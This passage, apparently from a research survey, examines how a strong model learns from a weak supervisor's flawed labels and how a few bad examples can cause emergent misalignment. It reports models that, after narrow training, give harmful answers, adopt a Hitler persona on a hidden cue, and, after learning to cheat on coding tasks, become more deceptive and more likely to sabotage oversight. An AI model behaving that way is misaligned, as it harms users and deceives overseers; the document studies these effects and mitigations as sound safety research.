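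The model also assumes that the labels are independent and that the student knows the error rate. The odds of a million to one are invented, because nobody has measured this preference in a real model. The student also has more than two rules to choose from. "Judge safety, but approve anything with a long comment" may be easier for a student to learn than complete imitation, and it would explain most of the engineer's mistakes.

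Gradient training, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, differs from the Bayesian model in other ways. Bayes' rule counts each label once, but developers often train on the same 50 labels several times, and every pass pushes the student to fit the mistakes more closely without adding any evidence. Stopping early limits how closely the student fits them. Training also tends to pick up easily extracted features first, even when another rule fits better. A large student can memorise eight mislabelled changes one by one. It then fits the labels as well as a student that imitates the engineer, but it may not repeat the engineer's habit on new code.

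### Bayesian accounts of in-context learning

Several researchers have used the same mathematics to describe learning from a prompt. In *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026), the odds between two possible tasks are the starting odds multiplied by how much better one task explains the examples. The starting odds take into account any written instruction, so an instruction can shift the odds without any labels. In the model above, an instruction that made the intended concept a thousand times more likely would offset about 21 labels at a 10% error rate.

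There is some evidence that trained models behave this way, at least on artificial tasks. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, closely tracked the ideal Bayesian predictor when it had to infer which family of tasks its examples came from. When the examples were noisier, the model needed more of them to identify the family.

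A model can do this without explicitly applying Bayes' rule. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), training on many noisy tasks can teach a model how far to trust the examples in a prompt, and the noisier the tasks, the closer its answers stay to its prior expectations. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) adds that the training tasks determine this balance, so developers can't adjust it directly. The engineer therefore can't set e to 16%, and a model that has mostly seen correct examples may treat the engineer's mistakes as deliberate.

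These accounts usually assume that the examples come from the task the model is supposed to learn, so the model succeeds if it converges on whatever produced the labels. When a weak supervisor's judgement produced the labels, a model that converges in this way learns to imitate the supervisor.

Some experiments contradict the crossover model's prediction that enough contrary labels will overcome any finite preference. In them, some models never fully adopted reversed labels, and *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* argues that small models can't. Perhaps those models had no usable version of the reversed rule to switch to, which in the crossover model would mean prior odds that no number of examples can overcome.

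### The luck of a small set

Eight labels are very safe in the crossover model, because even two mistakes among them shift the odds towards imitation by a factor of less than 200 at a 10% error rate. But the error rate in a set that small depends heavily on luck. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, 43% of sets of eight contain no mistakes and 38% contain one. The other 19% contain two or more, so at least a quarter of their labels are wrong. Only about 0.1% of sets of 50 have an error rate that high.

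If two of eight labels are wrong, the correct rule matches only six, and an irrelevant feature can fit the labels better by chance. Suppose the student could also consider 1,000 irrelevant yes-or-no features, each of which matches any given label half the time. About 35 of them would match at least seven of the eight labels. With 50 labels and five mistakes, the expected number of irrelevant features that fit better than the correct rule is less than one millionth.

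A student that adopted one of those 35 features would make new mistakes instead of copying the engineer's. Only the student's prior preference can prevent this, because the labels favor the wrong features. Having few labels can therefore reduce imitation and still lower accuracy.

### Gain and misfit

The mathematical theory of weak-to-strong training gives conditions under which a student must beat its supervisor. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove one of the simplest results:

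student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The misfit is the difference between the trained student's answers and the supervisor's. The misfit, the supervisor's error and the student's error are all average squared differences. If the supervisor's error is 10 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is at most 6. In the experiments, the student's gain over the supervisor was close to the misfit.

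In the proof, training finds the rule nearest to the supervisor's among all the rules the student can express. The theorem assumes that the student can express the true rule and any blend of two rules it can express. The blending assumption holds when training changes only a final linear layer. The supervisor, the student and the truth then form a triangle with an angle of at least 90 degrees at the student, and the inequality follows from Pythagoras' theorem.

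If a student can reproduce its supervisor exactly, its misfit is zero and the theorem guarantees no improvement. Misfit alone doesn't show improvement either, because a student that has learned badly also disagrees with its supervisor. The basic theorem rules out this problem by assuming unlimited weak labels. With n labels, the bound has extra terms that shrink only as 1/n^(1/4), so halving them takes 16 times as many labels. With 50 labels, the guarantee is very loose.

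Lang and colleagues explain why a student might not copy its supervisor's mistakes. Suppose a mislabelled film review has many close paraphrases with correct labels. A student that treats paraphrases alike can't reproduce the mistake without also getting the paraphrases wrong, so training on all the labels pushes it towards the right answer.

They tested this with a crude supervisor that called a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", and negative if it appeared less often. The supervisor mislabelled 11% of the negative reviews it covered and 33% of the positive ones. A simple classifier built on a pretrained model's representation of the text got 4% and 35% wrong, so it corrected most of the mistakes on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones. The researchers had measured more overlap between mislabelled reviews and their correctly labelled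 neighbours for negative reviews than for positive ones. A student that only counts words could have matched the supervisor's labels perfectly by learning the two-word rule.

The theory concerns neighbours among all possible reviews, and does not specify how many labels a student needs to benefit from those neighbours. In a set of 50 code changes, a mislabelled change may have no correctly labelled neighbour.

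### How many weak labels the theories call for

*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) shows that many very poor labels can be enough. The supervisor and student are linear classifiers with more features than training examples, and the features are normally distributed. The supervisor learns from n correct labels and then labels n^u new examples for the student, where u is greater than 1. If n is 50 and u is 1.5, the student gets about 354 weak labels.

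As n grows, the supervisor's accuracy in this setting falls to chance. The student could imitate the supervisor perfectly, but its accuracy approaches 100% if u is above a certain threshold and chance if u is below it. Above the threshold, the student succeeds because its features make the true pattern more prominent, so the slight signal in each label adds up faster than the errors do. In some cases, the same student would do no better than chance if it were trained directly on the smaller set of n correct labels.

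The theorem also requires an upper limit on the number of weak labels, and Wu and Sahai expect the student to start imitating the supervisor once labels far outnumber features. The sharp threshold describes what happens as problems grow ever larger, but in simulations where the supervisor learned from 50 correct labels, the student's accuracy improved gradually.

Zeinalpour and Najafi show that having few labels can be enough to filter out some of a supervisor's errors. Their supervisor and student are the same kind of linear model, trained in the same way until they fit their labels perfectly. With fewer labels than features, the student can't fully recover the supervisor. It mostly keeps the directions in which the data varies a lot, and if those directions hold more of the signal and less of the supervisor's noise, the student becomes more accurate than the supervisor. Once there are as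 many labels as features, the student copies the supervisor exactly and is no more accurate.

In the second model, the student has more features than the supervisor, and either labels or the student's features can be scarcer. The scarcer of the two limits what the student copies from the supervisor. If labels are scarcer, adding too many eliminates the student's gain over the supervisor, but if features are scarcer, more labels help.

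Language models show the same return to the supervisor's level. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) trained larger models on the outputs of smaller ones, using between 8 billion and 512 billion tokens. The larger models did better than their teachers only when this data was limited. With enough data, their loss rose again until it matched the teacher's. A set of 50 labels is far smaller, but these students were learning to predict text in general, and a student may need much less data to pick up a single habit from one engineer.

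### Scarce data, abundant data and early stopping

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies a student that learns its own features, a case the linear theories don't cover. Each artificial image contains two signal patches and one noise patch. The signals can be both easy, both hard or one of each. The supervisor is a linear network that can use only the easy signals, so it guesses when both are hard. The student is a two-layer network that can learn both kinds. It learns the hard signals from what Shin and colleagues call overlap examples, which here are images with one signal of each kind.

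In their main simulation, the supervisor was 85.1% accurate, and the outcome depended on the number of weak labels:

- With 75, the student fitted every label but did no better than the supervisor, because it had mostly memorised the noise in each image.
- With 2,000, it again fitted every label, mistakes included, but ended up more accurate than the supervisor.
- With 20,000, it became almost perfect early in training while still disagreeing with the wrong labels. As training went on, it fitted more of those labels and its accuracy fell.

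The first two cases belong to the data-scarce regime, where memorising noise dominates. The researchers prove that the student needs a minimum number of labels to succeed in this regime, and that halving the share of images with both kinds of signal quadruples this minimum. The third case is the data-abundant regime, where the student learns signals faster than it memorises noise. Here they prove that the student can correct the wrong labels if training stops early.

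They did not prove that accuracy later falls, but they suggest why it might. Once the student fits the correct labels well, they have little effect on the next update, while the wrong labels still produce large errors and so increasingly determine what the student learns.

A test on modified images of handwritten digits gave a similar pattern:

| Weak labels | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Gain |
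|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% | −1.4 points |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% | +2.4 |
| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% | +2.0 |
| 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.4% | +0.8 |
| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% | +0.7 |

The student's accuracy varied by one to four points between runs, and each size had only five runs, so the rise and fall is suggestive at best.

Other theories confirm that the way a student trains can have the same effect as a shortage of labels. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies networks in which only the last layer learns. At best, the student's error scales as the square of the supervisor's, so a tenfold reduction in the supervisor's error brings a hundredfold reduction in the student's. The improvement can be that large, smaller or absent, depending on when training stops. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong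 Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty on large weights and finds cases where, with more data, the student's error falls as fast as any method can guarantee, even though the supervisor's error doesn't fall at all.

### When the labels come from the wrong mix of examples

Even with unlimited labels, training can fail if the student's examples differ from those the supervisor learned on. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) covers tasks like Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the animal and the mismatched images form a minority group.

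In a linear model, both networks can represent the true rule, but the student separates the animal from its background more cleanly. If the minority share is the same in the supervisor's training data and the student's, the student always outperforms the supervisor once it has enough weak labels. If the shares differ, this gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference. When the supervisor's data has a 40% minority and the student's has 10%, the student may not gain from any number of weak labels if the minority and majority groups are different enough.

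Experiments on four image datasets mostly agreed. Giving the student more minority examples increased the gain when the supervisor had learned from balanced data, but reduced it when the supervisor had learned from very unbalanced data. This is probably because a supervisor trained on very unbalanced data labels minority examples badly, so adding more of them adds more systematic mistakes. An engineer who has mostly worked on login code could similarly add systematic mistakes by labelling a large batch of database changes to balance the set.

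### Where the theories agree about quantity

In every analysis that tracks the student's performance as the number of weak labels grows, too few labels can leave the student no better than its supervisor. The theories seem to conflict about what happens with more labels. Charikar and colleagues find that the student keeps its advantage over the supervisor even with unlimited labels, and Liu and colleagues find the same when the minority shares match. In the first model of Zeinalpour and Najafi, the advantage disappears.

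Whether more labels lead the student to copy the supervisor's mistakes depends mostly on whether the student can represent those mistakes. If it can't, no number of labels will teach it to make them, and more labels only reduce chance variation. If it can, enough labels and training will make it match the supervisor, mistakes included, unless something prevents this, such as early stopping or a penalty on large weights.

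These thresholds don't translate into a number of code changes, because they depend on quantities that nobody knows for a large language model student and a human supervisor, such as the number of features and the strength of each signal. The student can probably represent an engineer's trust in long comments easily, so the engineer shouldn't assume that it can't learn that trust.

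## When a few flawed examples change behaviour far beyond the task

A student that copies the engineer's trust in long comments will approve some dangerous code, but its mistakes stay within code review. A few wrong labels could do much more damage if they changed the student's general character, so that it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

### The insecure-code experiment

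*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case, first reported in February 2025. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests. None of the requests mentioned security, but every answer contained a security hole with no warning about it. On new coding requests, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

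The researchers also asked the fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model score the answers for harm and coherence. About 20% of the answers were misaligned, meaning coherent but clearly harmful or hostile to people, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. One answer suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband. The newer GPT-4.1 reached about 50% after the same kind of training. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

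Models trained on secure answers did not behave this way, so training on code was not enough to cause it. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did not show the same broad change either. In the most informative control, the user asked for the same insecure code, for example to teach a class, and this also prevented the effect on the standard questions. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters. An assistant looks malicious when it hides a security hole from a trusting user, but not when the user asked for insecure code.

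A developer can look for copied mistakes by comparing the student's verdicts on code with the engineer's, but that comparison would miss emergent misalignment in the student's advice on marriage. Copied mistakes and emergent misalignment also seem to change in opposite directions as models get stronger. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes, whereas emergent misalignment was nearly absent in weaker models and strongest in GPT-4.1. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* suggests that emergent misalignment is greater in stronger models because inferring malicious intent from a set of answers takes fairly advanced reasoning.

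### How many bad examples it takes

Training on 6,000 uniformly bad answers is very different from training on 50 labels with eight mistakes. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, kept the training set at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. GPT-4o became mildly misaligned when 75% of the code examples (4,500) were insecure. With health advice, it was enough for 25% of the examples (1,500) to be subtly wrong. The number and share of bad examples rose together, so these results can't show which one mattered.

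Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, also trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples. They report noticeable misalignment in finance, health and law only when more than 75% of the data was wrong, and none in coding. But they warn in their conclusion of a dramatic loss of safety at 10%, which contradicts these results, so the study is weak evidence about small shares of wrong data.

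Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that good examples can hide the problem without removing it. They trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful chat, then asked the usual questions with and without a cue from the training data. The cue was an instruction to answer inside a Python template. The table also includes two of their other experiments. One mixed poisonous fish recipes with harmless recipes for other dishes, and the other mixed 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography with 3,000 ordinary examples.

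| Training data | Model | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 20% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| 20% poisonous fish recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions that mentioned the sea or fish |
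| 3% Hitler answers | GPT-4.1 | nothing unusual | 11% |

The 90 Hitler answers were individually harmless; one, for example, named Wagner as a favourite composer. All of them came with an unusual formatting instruction, which became the cue for answering as Hitler. When the researchers used that instruction and asked the model its name, it answered "Hitler" 31% of the time.

On ordinary questions, the share of bad examples matters. Dubiński and colleagues note that training on a comparable amount of insecure code, with no good examples mixed in, had produced detectable misalignment without any cue. With the cue, the share mattered much less. Raising it from 20% to 90% added under three points for GPT-4o, and the Hitler experiment produced its effect with only 90 examples. None of these experiments varied the number of examples while holding the share fixed, so they don't establish a minimum.

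Wang and colleagues saw misalignment without a cue at 75% insecure code, which seems to conflict with the table. The difference may come from the good examples they mixed in, which were secure code and looked much like insecure code from the user's side. Chat looks very different from code, so a model can easily learn to behave badly in one setting and well in the other. If nearly all of the engineer's mistakes involve long comments, a model could similarly learn to treat long comments as a cue for those mistakes.

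*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that some bad examples cause more misalignment than others, and that which ones are worst depends on the model. The same eight mistakes could therefore do more damage in one student than in another.

### Two bad examples in a prompt

A model can show the same effect without any fine-tuning. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put eight examples of reckless advice in the prompt of Gemini 3.1 Pro and then asked 64 other questions. Across ten sets of examples, 31% of answers were misaligned after the examples of financial advice and 32% after those on extreme sports. The rates were nearly as high, 29% and 31%, when the team counted only the 35 questions furthest from money, danger, medicine and crime.

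The researchers also varied the number of examples they used from one financial set. The model gave misaligned answers 41% of the time with two examples, 40% with eight, 27% with 16 and 8% with 64. The decline might come from refusals, which became more common in the longer prompts, or from the particular examples added. Two examples were still clearly enough to cause misaligned answers in this model. All the examples in each prompt were bad, so the experiment does not show what two bad examples would do among 48 good ones.

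The presentation of the advice mattered as much as its content. When the same advice appeared as documents to consult, under 1% of answers were misaligned. Adding an instruction to continue in the same style raised the rate for financial documents from 0% to 68%. The engineer's labelled examples are closer to demonstrations than to documents, because they are meant to show the model how to answer.

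The effect was weak or absent in many models. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 11% of the time after the financial examples, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave none. But the team collected only 32 answers per condition from each of those last three models, too few to rule out a rate of several per cent.

### Why a broad trait can be easier to learn

The insecure answers fit at least two rules, "hide security holes in code" and "be a malicious assistant". As with any underspecified set of examples, which rule the model learns depends on its prior bias. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues report that models can learn the narrow rule, but that the general one is measurably more stable and more efficient. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the same team steered models away from the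 general rule by adding a penalty during fine-tuning that discourages changes in behaviour on other prompts.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several training schedules and found no strong case of a model that fitted the narrow data equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. Changes in the model's internal activity on the training prompts also overlapped substantially with changes on unrelated questions, as one would expect if a single adjustment caused both.

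Wang and colleagues looked for that adjustment inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret:

1. Record how active each of 2.1 million features is on the test questions, before and after fine-tuning on bad data.
2. Select the 1,000 whose activity has risen in a notable way.
3. Strengthen each one artificially in the original model and see which make it misaligned.
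4. Weaken the strongest of these in the misaligned models and see whether their behaviour improves.

The most powerful feature, which the team named the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The feature was already more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

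The researchers' explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character. Making one villainous character more prominent quickly reduces the loss, because it raises the probability of all the bad answers in the training set at once, but the model also picks up that character's other habits. Rewarding bad answers through reinforcement learning also produced broad misalignment in OpenAI's o3-mini, even though a score carries far less information than a written answer. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the trait is easy to specify. If so, a small amount of flawed supervision might be enough to bring it out.

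The toxic persona is probably not the whole explanation. Several of the other strong features involve sarcasm, and strengthening the toxic persona led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested 8 models and 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. They also warn that the rates depend on the questions, the judge and the scoring thresholds, so figures from different studies are only roughly comparable.

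The evidence from inside the model is weaker when the examples are in the prompt. Liu and colleagues found a pattern of activity that accompanied the misaligned condition in another open model, but strengthening it did not produce coherent misaligned answers.

### Would honest mistakes have the same effect?

Most of these datasets are deliberately flawed. An engineer who gets eight of 50 labels wrong gives much less reason to infer malice. The control in which users asked for insecure code supports this argument, since changing the apparent intent removed the effect on ordinary questions. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), which tries to predict misalignment from training data, also rates a dataset partly by whether its bad behaviour looks competent and intentional or more like random noise.

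Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on ordinary datasets written by people. It became mildly misaligned after 5 to 10 training steps, but also slightly incoherent, so some of the bad answers may reflect general damage to the model rather than a new character.

Other results suggest that honest mistakes still carry some risk. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice, and an engineer's mistakes are more likely to be subtle. Training data also doesn't have to be malicious to cause misalignment. In *Position* (2026), Gupta, Nutter and colleagues fine-tuned a model on harmless but unusual aesthetic preferences, and 5.9% of its coherent answers were misaligned. With a dataset of scatological preferences, the figure was 4.5%. They compare this with the 4.0% that another team found after training on insecure code, so the effect was small in both cases.

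A strong student may also recognise the security hole that the engineer missed. Training then rewards it for calling the change safe anyway, just as it would if the engineer were lying. Wang and colleagues say weak supervision is one way this kind of failure could arise, because a model could earn high scores for solutions whose errors nobody can detect. When they trained models to cheat on real coding problems, the models scored 0% on the main misalignment test but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

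### Reversing the effect with good examples

A few good examples can reverse much of this misalignment. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4o model, already trained on 6,000 insecure code answers, on secure code. About 120 examples reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. A similar number of correct health answers reduced them to 0.5%, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

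In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) saw an even faster reversal when they trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. Just 40 safe examples brought a major drop in misalignment. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the team matched the lengths, the rapid reversal largely disappeared. Good examples can therefore appear to repair a model when part of the change comes from a difference in style.

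Dubiński and colleagues tested whether misalignment survives retraining. After GPT-4o was retrained on 10,000 helpful chat examples, it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. With the coding cue, the rate was about ten times higher, but still only 0.41%.

They also describe a more worrying result from MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), whose models had learned to cheat in reinforcement learning. Safety training on chat eliminated misalignment in chat, but up to 70% of the misalignment remained in some tests where the models acted as agents. An engineer who retrains a student on good conversations should therefore test it again on code, including the long comments.

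### Explaining the flaw away

The developer can also use inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that asks for the flaw or makes it expected, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. The flawed answers then look like obedience, so they are weaker evidence of how the model should normally behave. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues added the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts. This substantially reduced emergent misalignment in three settings and left intact the narrow behaviour that the examples taught.

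Dubiński and colleagues report that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's production reinforcement learning. In their own tests, it often left the behaviour in place but made it depend on a cue in the prompt. They retrained GPT-4.1 on the Hitler data with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When tested without that instruction, most of the models almost never called themselves Hitler, compared with 31% before the retraining, but they did so nearly every time when it was included. Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back in some models.

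Controls based on an innocent explanation have the same weakness. When GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, it looked safe on the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned preparing class materials. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts most likely to bring back suppressed behaviour produce internal activity similar to the inoculation prompt's. This similarity predicts a prompt's effect better than the prompt's wording does, which could help developers search for cues they would not have guessed.

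Some training methods cause less misalignment outside the task. Dubiński and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers to trivia questions, then tested them with the original inoculation prompt. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time after training on another model's wrong answers, but 11.6% after training on its own. Misalignment also fell when the training included written reasoning, which can state that the user wants a wrong answer. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 3.1% with reasoning, compared with 18.4% in an earlier run without it, though the training format accounted for part of the drop.

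Another option is to prepare the model before training it on the bad examples. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) did this during midtraining and later fine-tuned the models on risky advice. One version reduced misaligned answers from 41% to 17% on questions outside the subject of that advice. Inoculation prompting did about as well on those questions and better on questions within the subject.

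The engineer would struggle to know what to write in the training prompt because they don't know which labels are wrong. If they did, they could correct them. They could still say that the labels come from a reviewer who sometimes misses security holes, which is true and doesn't require finding the mistakes. But the developers in the inoculation experiments already knew the flaw in their data, so those experiments don't show whether such a vague warning would work.

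## Training the student to keep the intent and drop the mistakes

A developer who can't find the wrong labels can still reduce their influence by stopping training early, giving some weight to the student's own predictions, or discarding the labels most likely to be wrong. Each method requires some reason to trust the student over the supervisor, and most failures happen when that reason is missing.

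### Early stopping

In early stopping, the developer keeps the version of the student that does best on held-out examples. When the weak supervisor labeled those examples, Burns and colleagues got only about a third of the possible gain on language tasks.

The reason is simple arithmetic. On a task with two possible labels, let p be the supervisor's accuracy, a the share of its correct labels that the student matches, and b the share of its wrong labels that the student matches. Then

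agreement with the weak labels = p × a + (1 − p) × b

true accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

When the student copies more of the supervisor's mistakes, its agreement with the weak labels rises by exactly as much as its accuracy falls. Suppose the supervisor is right 80% of the time. Halfway through training, the student matches 92% of the correct labels and 40% of the wrong ones, so agreement is 81.6% and accuracy is 85.6%. By the end, it matches 94% of the correct labels and 70% of the wrong ones, so agreement has risen to 89.2% but accuracy has fallen to 81.2%. Choosing the version that agrees most with the weak labels would therefore select the later one, although it is 4.4 points less accurate.

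Trusted labels would remove this bias, but with 50 of them, a drop of 4.4 points is about two cases. A set that small would reliably detect only a much larger drop.

Burns and colleagues also tried several general ways to stop a model from fitting its labels too closely, including penalizing large weights, restricting how far the weights can change, and adding random noise to the labels. None improved results significantly. These methods make both correct and wrong labels harder to learn. The team notes that its students were already bad at imitating their supervisors, so such limits might matter more when imitation is easy.

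### The confidence loss

The team's best method for language tasks trains the student partly on its own answers:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student's prediction, weak label) + α × CE(student's prediction, student's own answer)

CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss in fine-tuning. The student's own answer is its current prediction, rounded to yes or no. The formula is equivalent to training on a blend of the weak label and the student's answer. Suppose the weak label gives a code change an 80% chance of being safe, but the student predicts it is dangerous. With α at 0.75, the blended target is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0, or a 20% chance of being safe, so the student can keep its prediction.

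The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. The student first learns the task from the weak labels, which then have less influence as α rises. The team also set the rounding threshold so that half of each batch counted as "yes", which suited its balanced datasets. If only one code change in 20 is dangerous, the engineer would need a different threshold, and would have to know roughly how common dangerous changes are to set it.

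With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. The loss also made the choice of stopping point less important. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, stopping training at the best point would have added only about 5 points of PGR, compared with 15 under ordinary training.

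Smaller students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than without it, probably because their own answers were not much better than the labels. The method helps only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with the supervisor. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) tested the loss with GPT-2 supervising Qwen-14B, an open model from 2023. On science questions, the loss raised PGR from 46% to 61%. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, PGR fell from 4% to −11%, so the student ended up worse than its supervisor. Mallen and Belrose saw no benefit in their experiments on label budgets.

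The loss reinforces whatever answer the student already leans towards, including one copied from the supervisor. If the student has learned to approve long comments by the time α is high, training on its own answers will strengthen the habit.

### Training on the task's text

A developer can also prepare the student before it sees any labels. For reward modelling, Burns and colleagues first trained the model to predict the text of the conversations and candidate answers, good and bad, without the human preferences. They hoped this would make differences between answers more prominent in the model's internal state. The engineer could do the same with thousands of unlabelled code changes.

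This raised PGR by about 10 to 20 points, even though the strong ceiling had the same extra training. Adding perfect early stopping brought PGR to 30–40%. But some of the candidate answers may have come from people or stronger models, so the student may have learned what good answers look like from the text itself.

Training on flawed labels can also make the right answer easier to find inside the model. On a set of language tasks, a linear probe trained on correct labels reached 72% accuracy using the original model's internal activity, and 78% after the model was fine-tuned on weak labels. Full fine-tuning on correct labels reached 82%. The engineer could therefore fine-tune on the weak labels and use the trusted ones to train a probe, although the comparison does not show how few trusted labels that probe would need.

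### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

In bootstrapping, a small model labels examples for a slightly larger one, which labels new examples for an even larger one. Burns and colleagues tried this on chess, where students recovered much less of the gap when they were far stronger than their supervisors. They put two intermediate models between the smallest and the largest and used 50,000 new puzzles at each step. This recovered more of the gap, especially for the largest students.

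Bootstrapping produced small gains on language tasks and none on reward modelling. A big gap between supervisor and student had not hurt PGR on those tasks, so there was less reason to divide the gap into steps. Bootstrapping also offers little protection against a habit that is easy to learn, because each model can pass it on to the next. The engineer's first step would still rely on the same 50 labels.

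### Filtering by the supervisor's confidence

Filtering discards doubtful labels after the supervisor has given them, unlike active learning, which chooses examples before they are labeled. The simplest filter needs no trusted labels. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of examples in each category on which the weak supervisor was most confident. This helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not once accuracy reached 70% to 80%. This may be because the filter also removes difficult examples that the student could have learned from, a loss that matters more as the labels improve.

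### Trust functions

*Trust Functions* uses the supervisor's internal activity to predict which labels are correct. The method has four steps:

1. Have the supervisor answer questions whose correct answers are known, and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Train a small network to predict those marks from the supervisor's internal state at the end of its answer.
3. Use the network to score the supervisor's labels on new questions, and keep the highest-scoring ones.
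4. Fine-tune the student on what remains.

The table shows students' accuracy after training on equal numbers of examples. In the unfiltered case, the researchers picked the weak labels at random.

| Task | Supervisor and student | Unfiltered | Filtered | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | OLMo2 1B and 13B | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| General knowledge | Qwen3 0.6B and 14B | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
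| Mathematics | Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.1 8B | 43.0% | 51.1% | 51.7% |
| Chess | OLMo2 1B and 13B | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Chess | Qwen3 0.6B and 14B | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

Llama scored 45.8% on the mathematics test before any training. Training on unfiltered labels lowered that score, while training on filtered labels raised it. The clearest failure was OLMo2 on chess, where most of the gap to the score from training on correct labels remained.

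Some students trained on filtered data beat those trained on correct labels, which suggests that filtering does more than remove mistakes. About 95% of the chess labels that Qwen's filter kept were correct. Correcting the other 5% slightly lowered the 14B student's accuracy, to 43.6%, so most of its advantage came from which puzzles the filter kept. The filter favoured easier puzzles, but this student reached only 35.9% when trained on randomly chosen puzzles of the same difficulty.

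Filtering also made bootstrapping more effective. When the researchers bootstrapped from the 0.6B model to the 14B model in steps, the final student scored 39.1% with unfiltered labels, one point more than in a single jump. Filtering at every step raised this to 48.2%, compared with 44.1% for a single filtered jump.

The filter needs a large number of trusted labels. The general-knowledge filter learned from about 100,000 exam questions. In a separate test on chess, a filter trained on 100 trusted labels ranked a random correct label above a random wrong one 76% of the time. This rose to 84% with 1,000 labels, 89% with 10,000 and 96% with 50,000. The trusted labels can come from a different dataset, but the questions need the same format. A filter trained on chess and used on multiple-choice questions scored 56%, barely better than guessing.

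The students trained on little of the weak data. The mathematics student used 500 of roughly 7,500 problems, and the general-knowledge students used at most 2,000 questions per dataset. The general-knowledge experiments used correct answers to decide how many labels to keep, which the engineer could not do. Another version, which sets the cutoff from a small trusted sample and aims for at most 10% wrong labels, kept 16.1% of the pool. Its safety margin is cautious enough that, at 95% confidence, justifying a cutoff would take 150 trusted checks without a mistake.

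A trust function has no access to a human engineer's internal state. A developer could try to predict the engineer's mistakes from clues such as stated confidence or comment length, but 50 labels would be very few to learn from.

### Using weak labels only where the student needs them

Lang and colleagues judge the student's knowledge instead of the supervisor's, so their method can work with human labels. They first have the student answer questions with known answers, then train it to predict which ones it will get right. On the new task, if the student gives itself at least an 80% chance of knowing the answer, it trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

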